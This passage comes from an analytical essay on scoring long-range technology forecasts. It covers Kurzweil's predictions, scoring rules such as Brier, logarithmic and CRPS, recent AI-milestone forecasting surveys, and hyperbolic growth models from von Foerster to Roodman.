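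Kurzweil and IEEE Spectrum also disagreed over the word "commonly" in his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used. Kurzweil said they were, because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors already used stacked layers. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. Kurzweil's own review cites a very similar figure, apparently as support for his prediction. Since the two sides more or less agreed about the chips themselves, their dispute was over how widely a product must be used to count as common.

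A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides a passage into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and then that local roads were "still predominantly conventional". One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two, though his only correct prediction was that local roads would mostly stay the same. If the volunteer had graded the passage as one prediction, Kurzweil would have scored zero.

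Graders can test a generous reading of a prediction by asking whether it would have made the prediction true on the day it was made. If so, the reading is too generous, because it leaves nothing to predict. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. IEEE Spectrum points out that if he meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true in 2005, and many people in the audience probably had such a device in their pocket. A reading can pass this test and still be too generous.

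### What a hit rate leaves out

Armstrong told the judges of the 2019 predictions to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. This made their job simpler, but the hit rate doesn't measure how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for instance, had won all 23 of his settled bets by 2022, mostly by betting against people with extreme opinions. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but nobody could use those bets to work out what the world will be like in 2040.

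Armstrong defended Kurzweil by arguing that the predictions were not yes-or-no questions, so even 30% correct was much better than chance. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, the answer was that there was no decent way. Random predictions would nearly all be false, but anyone who knows a little about the world can do better than that.

The baseline strongly affects how good a forecasting record looks. For example, suppose well-informed people in 1999 would have given each of 100 predictions a 10% chance. About ten should come true. If the predictions are independent, luck would produce 30 or more hits only about once in 40 million tries. But if the same people had given each prediction a 50% chance, 30 hits would be a poor result.

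The predictions may also depend on one another. One commenter imagined a forecaster who makes a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, almost all of which would be right or wrong together. Suppose our 100 predictions come in ten blocks of ten, and everything in a block depends on one development, such as cheaper chips. Thirty hits would then mean that three of the ten blocks succeeded. If each block had a 10% chance, three or more would succeed by luck about 7% of the time. Dependence can also lower a forecaster's score. The five unanimous failures for 2019 look a lot like one mistake about virtual reality, counted five times.

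Armstrong's reply is right in principle, since a 30% hit rate on bold predictions could be excellent. But a forecaster deserves extra credit for bold predictions only when they come true, and Kurzweil's correct predictions were often not bold. The safest included continued economic growth without a global collapse and the wide use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

The best baseline for grading a prediction would be what other people expected when it was made. One reader of Armstrong's results had read Kurzweil's book in high school, marked in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. A few dozen such copies would be more useful than another panel of judges. Without them, we can at least check what already existed when a prediction was made. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use networked computers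 for everyday tasks, but IEEE Spectrum notes that the French were already buying train tickets and looking up phone numbers on nearly three million Minitel terminals in 1987. Kurzweil still deserves some credit, because other people doubted that the idea would catch on in the United States.

The simplest baseline is to reject every prediction. Someone who did this for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions would have agreed with 67% of the verdicts, against Kurzweil's 24%. The comparison is unfair to Kurzweil because coming up with predictions is harder than rejecting them, but it does show that a reader in 1999 should not have considered a typical prediction in the book more likely than not to come true.

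### Kahn's hundred innovations

In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes their scale, which ran from "Bingo" for a remarkable success through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" This scale is better than Armstrong's in one way, because it separates late forecasts from wrong ones. But it also grades how impressive a forecast was along with its accuracy, since a forecast had to be remarkable as well as right to earn a "Bingo".

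A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. This is fairly strict, since seven votes for "Okay" and one for "Not Yet" would not be enough. About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He thinks this was because computing already had steady trends in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling. This let more people experiment, which kept the trends going.

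This is the best evidence in these gradings for Kurzweil's approach, since he too relies on trends in computing. He probably did so much worse over a shorter horizon partly because he was more specific. Business use of computers can become pervasive in many ways, but Kurzweil predicted particular products and how people would use them. A few of his claims, such as brain-scale computing for $1,000, are quantitative, so we can check them against data without asking a panel.

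Muehlhauser points out that Albright had no baseline either, so we don't know how obvious the forecasts seemed in 1967. Unusually, we do have some idea of how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five" (between 17% and 83%), to a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were more than 83% likely. Only 45% came true, so they were badly overconfident, however hard the forecasts were.

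Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for other studies that systematically graded long-range forecasts and found only a few, which shared many of these weaknesses. Ideally, researchers would collect forecasts now, under controlled conditions, and wait at least ten years to grade them.

### Which methods did better

Futurists score much lower when a prediction counts as correct only if every part of it is right. By this standard, only 4 of the 59 gradable entries (7%) on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions were correct. The physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% right in the first part of *Visions* (1997), and Patrick Dixon got about 10% right in *Futurewise* (1998). All three relied on a few big ideas, above all that exponential trends would continue, and applied them to subjects they did not know well.

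Dixon's forecast failed even though the trend behind it was correct. He saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many lines by 2005. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones instead. Kurzweil sometimes started from an inflated trend. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

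People who knew their subject in detail did better. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions, mostly about software over the next five to ten years, and about half came true as written. In internal memos from the 1990s, Microsoft executives correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, although they gave no dates. Yegge and the Microsoft executives were also quick to point out their own mistakes, while Kurzweil kept using the same method after most of his predictions had failed.

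These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the percentages reflect one reader's strict grading, and Yegge and Microsoft were included because they already seemed to have good records. Many experts with inside knowledge have also been wrong. For example, Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

### From gadgets to the singularity

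If Kurzweil had been right about every gadget, we would have good reason to trust his judgement about consumer technology. We would have only slightly more reason to expect an intelligence explosion, because people who expect ordinary progress could also have predicted small computers and wireless networks.

His failed predictions are weak evidence against an explosion for a similar reason. Many gadgets fail because people don't want them or won't pay for them. Schools and offices could have moved most of their classes and meetings online years before 2020, but they preferred not to. An intelligence explosion would depend much more on what machines can do inside a few laboratories than on what consumers want.

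A hit rate also gives every statement the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. A strict grader marks this false, because genetic algorithms never became that important. But the half about neural networks was right, and it is better evidence of his grasp of AI than all his mistakes about virtual reality. To learn about the singularity from his record, we would have to select his statements about AI in advance and grade them separately. There are few, so the result would be uncertain.

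The grades for Kurzweil's predictions about gadgets are relevant to his date for the singularity because he used the law of accelerating returns to predict both. His predictions were usually too early. Some readers of the 2019 results wondered whether he is always about ten years early or whether everything takes twice as long as he expects. If he is ten years early, most of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long, they should be true by 2039. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045, which the ten-year correction moves to 2055 and the doubling moves to 2085. Both corrections assume that he is equally early about everything. If he was better at predicting software than hardware and biology, they probably put the date for AI too late.

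## Scoring probabilities for events that may not have happened yet

Kurzweil mostly gave dates without probabilities, so his graders could only mark each prediction right or wrong. Many recent forecasters state probabilities, so we can give someone who said 90% more credit than someone who said 60% if the event happens, and a larger penalty if it doesn't. A scoring rule does this by turning a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

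### One yes-or-no question

Let *p* be the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define the two most common proper rules. The Brier score is

(*p* − *y*)²

and runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. The logarithmic score is

*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, so the tables below reverse its sign to make it a penalty. Lower is then better under both rules.

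The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say 70%. If they say 100%, they can expect 0.30, which is worse. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not proper, because 51% and 99% get the same credit.

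The two rules differ most on forecasts that were confident and wrong. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022 domain experts gave this a probability of 8.6%, while superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting mainly political events, gave it 2.3%. The table adds three other probabilities for comparison.

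| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, the Brier rule penalises forecasts of 2.3% and 0.1% almost equally. The logarithmic rule penalises the 0.1% forecast nearly twice as heavily, and it gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset. The logarithmic rule therefore suits arguments about an intelligence explosion better, since some of the disagreement is between people who give it a few per cent and people who give it almost no chance. However, one wrongly judged question can ruin a good logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues show that if some questions resolve incorrectly, forecasters can improve their logarithmic scores by reporting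 less extreme probabilities than they believe.

People also praise forecasters for calibration, which means that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can achieve it without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but knows more about the Church. Both proper rules give the second forecaster the better score, with a total Brier score of 0.85 against 0.99 and a total logarithmic penalty of 3.2 against 5.6.

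### A probability spread over many years

Forecasters of AI usually spread their probability over a range of dates. We can score this by treating each year as a separate question, "Will it have happened by the end of this year?", and adding up the Brier scores. In yearly steps, this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = Σ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))²

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by the end of year *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 0 before the year of the event and 1 from that year onwards. The CRPS rewards near misses, so if the event comes in 2028, a forecaster who put most of their probability on 2027 scores better than one who put most of it on 2040. The logarithmic rule doesn't reward near misses, because it uses only the probability assigned to 2028.

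If the event has not happened yet, we count only the years observed so far. *H*(*t*) is 0 in all of them, so the CRPS is the sum of *F*(*t*)² up to the present. The logarithmic penalty is −ln(1 − *F*) for the latest year, where 1 − *F* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened by then.

Suppose two people published forecasts at the start of 2022. The early forecaster gave the event 8% in each of the ten years from 2022 to 2031, leaving 20% for later or never. The late forecaster gave it 2% in each year, leaving 80%. By the end of 2026 the event has not happened. The early forecaster's cumulative probabilities for the five years were 8%, 16%, 24%, 32% and 40%, so the CRPS is 0.0064 + 0.0256 + 0.0576 + 0.1024 + 0.16 = 0.352. The same sum for the late forecaster is 0.022. The table shows these interim scores and two possible final outcomes.

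| What happens | CRPS, early forecaster | CRPS, late forecaster | Log penalty, early | Log penalty, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No event by the end of 2026 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Event in 2028, scored over 2022–2031 | 1.02 | 2.79 | 2.53 | 3.91 |
| No event by the end of 2031 | 2.46 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The late forecaster is ahead in 2026, but would fall behind if the event came two years later. The early forecaster's CRPS is sixteen times the late forecaster's, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The logarithmic penalties measure that strength correctly. The late forecaster gave a 90% probability to the event not happening by 2026 and the early forecaster gave 60%, so the odds favor the late forecaster by only 1.5 to 1.

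The scorer must use the same final year whether or not the event has happened. Suppose the scorer stopped at 2026 for pending events but counted every year to 2031 for events that had occurred. The answer for every extra year would be "yes", so forecasters could improve their scores by exaggerating their later probabilities. Leaving out unfinished questions causes a similar problem. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can close early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answer could be inferred in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another. Grading only the AI questions that had closed by 2026 would therefore favor forecasters who expect everything to happen soon.

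Even a fair interim score doesn't measure disagreement about later years. Two people who gave the same probabilities up to 2026 will tie, even if one expects an explosion in 2027 and the other thinks it is impossible.

### Why one success proves little

An intelligence explosion would presumably happen only once, so forecasters can be scored on its date only once. If 100 people each picked a year at random from the next fifty, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them would pick the right year and seem skilled despite having guessed.

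Even with many questions, it takes a long time to tell good forecasters apart. Suppose a type of event happens 60% of the time, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 50%. The better forecaster gains an average of about 0.02 per question on the logarithmic rule, so it would take about 150 independent questions, on average, for the record to favour them by 20 to 1. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) make the same point about presidential elections, which are much more frequent than an intelligence explosion, in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*.

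In a small sample, one outcome can noticeably change the scores. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores across 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won instead, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters lead either way, but that one race changes each score by more than the original gap between them. In a larger contest, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, but the questions varied too much for the contest to show which group was better.

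Questions about one technology are also likely to share causes, as Kurzweil's failed predictions about virtual reality did, and this lets people win forecasting contests by gambling. Suppose twenty questions about AI in 2027 all depend on whether one training method keeps working, and the chance of that is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% to everything and gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 100% to everything gets either 0 or 1, which is worse on average. But if some people gamble on yes and others on no, a gambler will always come first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest described choosing answers to "maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues recommend scoring people over several separate periods, with forecasts made on different dates, since a gambler is unlikely to win every time.

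### Milestones that arrived early

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Institute has scored the first 38 to resolve, four of which concerned AI milestones. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

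| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. How much this favours the experts depends on how much the questions overlap. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, giving odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they all measured only the general speed of AI progress, we should count them as one question and take a typical ratio, which gives 2.8 to 1. The right odds are probably closer to 2.8 to 1, because the same advances in language models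 drove all four results.

The experts may also have done better because they expected more progress in everything. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

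The correlations between people's short-range accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose views about the distant future to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't carry over to long-range forecasts, because luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions and would hide a modest correlation. But neither side in the argument about long-term risk can claim from these results to have the better forecasters.

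There are also general reasons to doubt that accuracy on one kind of question carries over to another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will pass 90% on a test next year and badly calibrated on when it will reach human-level intelligence. The first question is precise and gives quick feedback, unlike the second. A commenter in the forum discussion *The case for AGI by 2030* adds that the 2022 superforecasters earned that title by forecasting near-term politics, then got their forecasts of computing power for AI badly wrong. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly this skill declines on unusual ones.

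### A year of forecasts about AI

The website AI Digest ran a test with more questions about AI itself, asking people to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Actual |
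|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
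| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact and only Cybench far off. But the survey's timing helped the FrontierMath forecast a lot. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open. That score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement.

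Respondents did worse on effects in the wider world. Revenue was nearly double their median forecast, partly because the starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling a more recent figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Respondents also gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings in three areas. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question.

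Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on each of the five benchmarks, for an average of 81%, but only 58% did on revenue. The benchmark average is limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone forecast the same five outcomes and Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together. Slightly faster progress that year could have made the whole group look overconfident.

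### How the expected dates have moved

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For Wave 8, in April and May 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

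These years are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If we include it, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians. The forecasts are also about what panellists will agree on, and a forecaster might expect the technology to arrive before the agreement. After critics objected to a similar mix-up in the first wave's results, the Institute reworded its report.

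The panel had not asked this AGI question before, so the answers can't show how far people moved their dates. After nine months, it did repeat a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

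Other surveys suggest earlier dates. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. The Wave 8 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047, though the definition and the people were different. Sarma and colleagues cite a cleaner comparison between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 13-year revision is hard to interpret because the later survey's two medians are 69 years apart, even though the questions seem to describe nearly the same event.

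Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on nearer milestones. The Wave 8 experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026) checked other forecasts from the panel, including some of Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, predicting scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

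### Whether to trust slow forecasters less

If someone based their date for an intelligence explosion on when they expected milestones like these, that date should now be earlier. It is less clear that we should also put less trust in their forecast of whether an explosion will happen at all.

The usual defense of these forecasts is that benchmarks measure something narrower than general ability. The AI Digest survey offers some support, since people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean, as the forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of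 code. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, found that high RE-Bench scores alone would do little to change forecasts of a threefold acceleration in AI progress.

This reply is most convincing from people who made it before the scores came in, and it is now weaker in mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas, and so gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September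 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. People can therefore no longer cite a lack of original mathematics as evidence against an explosion, although mathematical answers are unusually easy to check.

Predicting AI milestones correctly doesn't make someone an authority on an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the best AI forecasters succeeded largely by taking trend lines seriously, and that their predictions about politics and culture were much less accurate. A trend line for test scores doesn't show whether machines that improve machines will speed up or run into diminishing returns. Forecasters who predicted milestones too late should therefore lose a good deal of credibility about dates and rather less about the mechanism. Even on dates, relying on the group with the better record might not make the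 forecast earlier, since the superforecasters in Wave 8 expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did.

The 2022 tournament will allow another comparison in 2030, when the Institute scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, which both groups thought much more likely, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

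## Telling steady growth from accelerating growth

The best forecasters of AI milestones mostly extended trend lines, but forecasters can fit different curves to the same data and predict very different futures. Most of the argument about an intelligence explosion involves three curves. In the table, *x* is the quantity that grows and *t* is time.

| Curve | Equation | Solution | Growth rate as *x* rises |
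|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d*x*/d*t* = *rx* | *x* = *x*₀e^(*rt*) | Stays at *r* |
| Hyperbolic | d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² | *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)) | Rises in proportion to *x* |
| Logistic | d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*L*) | *x* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))) | Falls in a straight line to zero |

Here *x*₀ is the starting level, *T* is the date when the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity, *L* is the ceiling of the logistic curve, and *m* is the date when the logistic curve reaches half of *L*. The constants *r* and *k* set the speed.

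The last column gives the basic check, which is to plot each period's percentage growth rate against the level of *x* rather than time. A flat line means exponential growth, a rising line means hyperbolic growth, and a falling line means logistic growth.

If growth is hyperbolic, the current growth rate also gives the time left until *x* becomes infinite. The growth rate is *kx*, and since *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), it equals 1/(*T* − *t*). The time left is therefore 1 divided by the growth rate, so growth of 4% a year means 25 years left. Five years later the growth rate should be 5%, which leaves 20 years and gives the same date. If growth is exponential, the rate will still be 4%, and the calculation will give 25 years again. The implied date therefore stays the same under hyperbolic growth, recedes by one year every year under exponential growth, and recedes faster under logistic growth.

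A related check is to plot 1/*x* against time, a technique that *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) calls the "method of reciprocal values". Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line falling toward zero, which is easier to recognize by eye than a hyperbola.

### The population singularity of 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete. People can communicate and cooperate, the three reasoned, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

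*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve in the table. The estimates typically differed from it by about 7%. The fit left a margin of five and a half years either way, and the exact day was a joke. As the population researcher Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, it was von Foerster's birthday.

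The next table compares the formula with estimates that the economist Michael Kremer later used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last figure is a United Nations estimate from Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
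| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

From 1500 to 1990, the formula is within about 20% of Kremer's estimates. Its predictions for the thirty years after publication were about as accurate as its fit to earlier centuries. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was larger than the formula predicted. But the formula's later predictions rose steeply. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, it implied that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. On November 13, 2026, the population was about 8.3 billion.

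Anyone tracking the growth rate would have seen the failure coming. The next table applies the "1 divided by the growth rate" rule to Kremer's figures, counting from the middle of each period. The last row is based on Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

| Period | Growth per year | Implied date of infinity |
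|---|---:|---:|
| 1900–1920 | 0.83% | 2030 |
| 1930s | 1.08% | 2028 |
| 1940s | 1.28% | 2023 |
| 1950s | 1.82% | 2010 |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 2015 |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 2029 |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 2040 |
| About 2020 | 1.05% | 2115 |

For the first half of the twentieth century, the implied date stayed close to von Foerster's. The post-war population boom made it earlier. After the 1960s it moved later by more than ten years per decade, faster than it would have under exponential growth. By 1990 population growth had clearly stopped accelerating, although the formula's population figure was still only 6% off.

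Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but unfair to the article, which called for holding the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, also argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected some limit to take effect first. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. It didn't, so the formula was useless for predicting the doomsday date, although it described past growth well.

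### From population to world output

Kremer offered a reason why population growth should have accelerated. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, which everyone can use without using them up. For most of history, better technology also meant more food, which increased the population rather than income per person. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size.

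If that were exactly right, the growth rate divided by the population would be constant. In Kremer's data, this ratio stays between 0.3 and 0.75 percentage points per billion people in every period from 1650 to the 1970s, but it is nearly 7 for 5000 BC. Ancient growth rates were so small that a small absolute error changes the ratio a lot, and Kremer gave long periods more weight in his regressions for a similar reason. When he estimated the power of population that best predicted growth, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. A value of 1 gives von Foerster's curve.

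Kremer also ran a test that didn't depend on the shape of a curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people mean more inventions, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans arrived, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of this order arising by chance is 1 in 120. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from only five cases, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could farm. Kremer's simplest model also predicted only about a sixth of the population density found in the Americas.

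In his fuller model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough, which allows for the slowdown after the 1960s. Population then stops being a good measure of the process, and world output is the obvious replacement.

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*, with random shocks that carry forward into later growth. *B* = 0 means exponential growth, *B* = 1 gives von Foerster's curve, and any value above 0 makes output reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55. Starting from 2019, the model gave a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of no explosion. That probability holds only if the model has the right form, which is the main thing in dispute. *On the probability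 distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047.

He illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, and if it doubles technology as well, output quadruples. There is then four times as much to invest, so every input triples in the next generation and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Growth speeds up because every input, including technology and people, increases with output.

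### Objections to the long-run fit

For most of history, estimates of world output depend on estimates of population, so they don't independently confirm the population series. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so researchers estimate early output largely by multiplying population by a subsistence income. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times $400. Any error in the ancient population figures therefore carries over to output.

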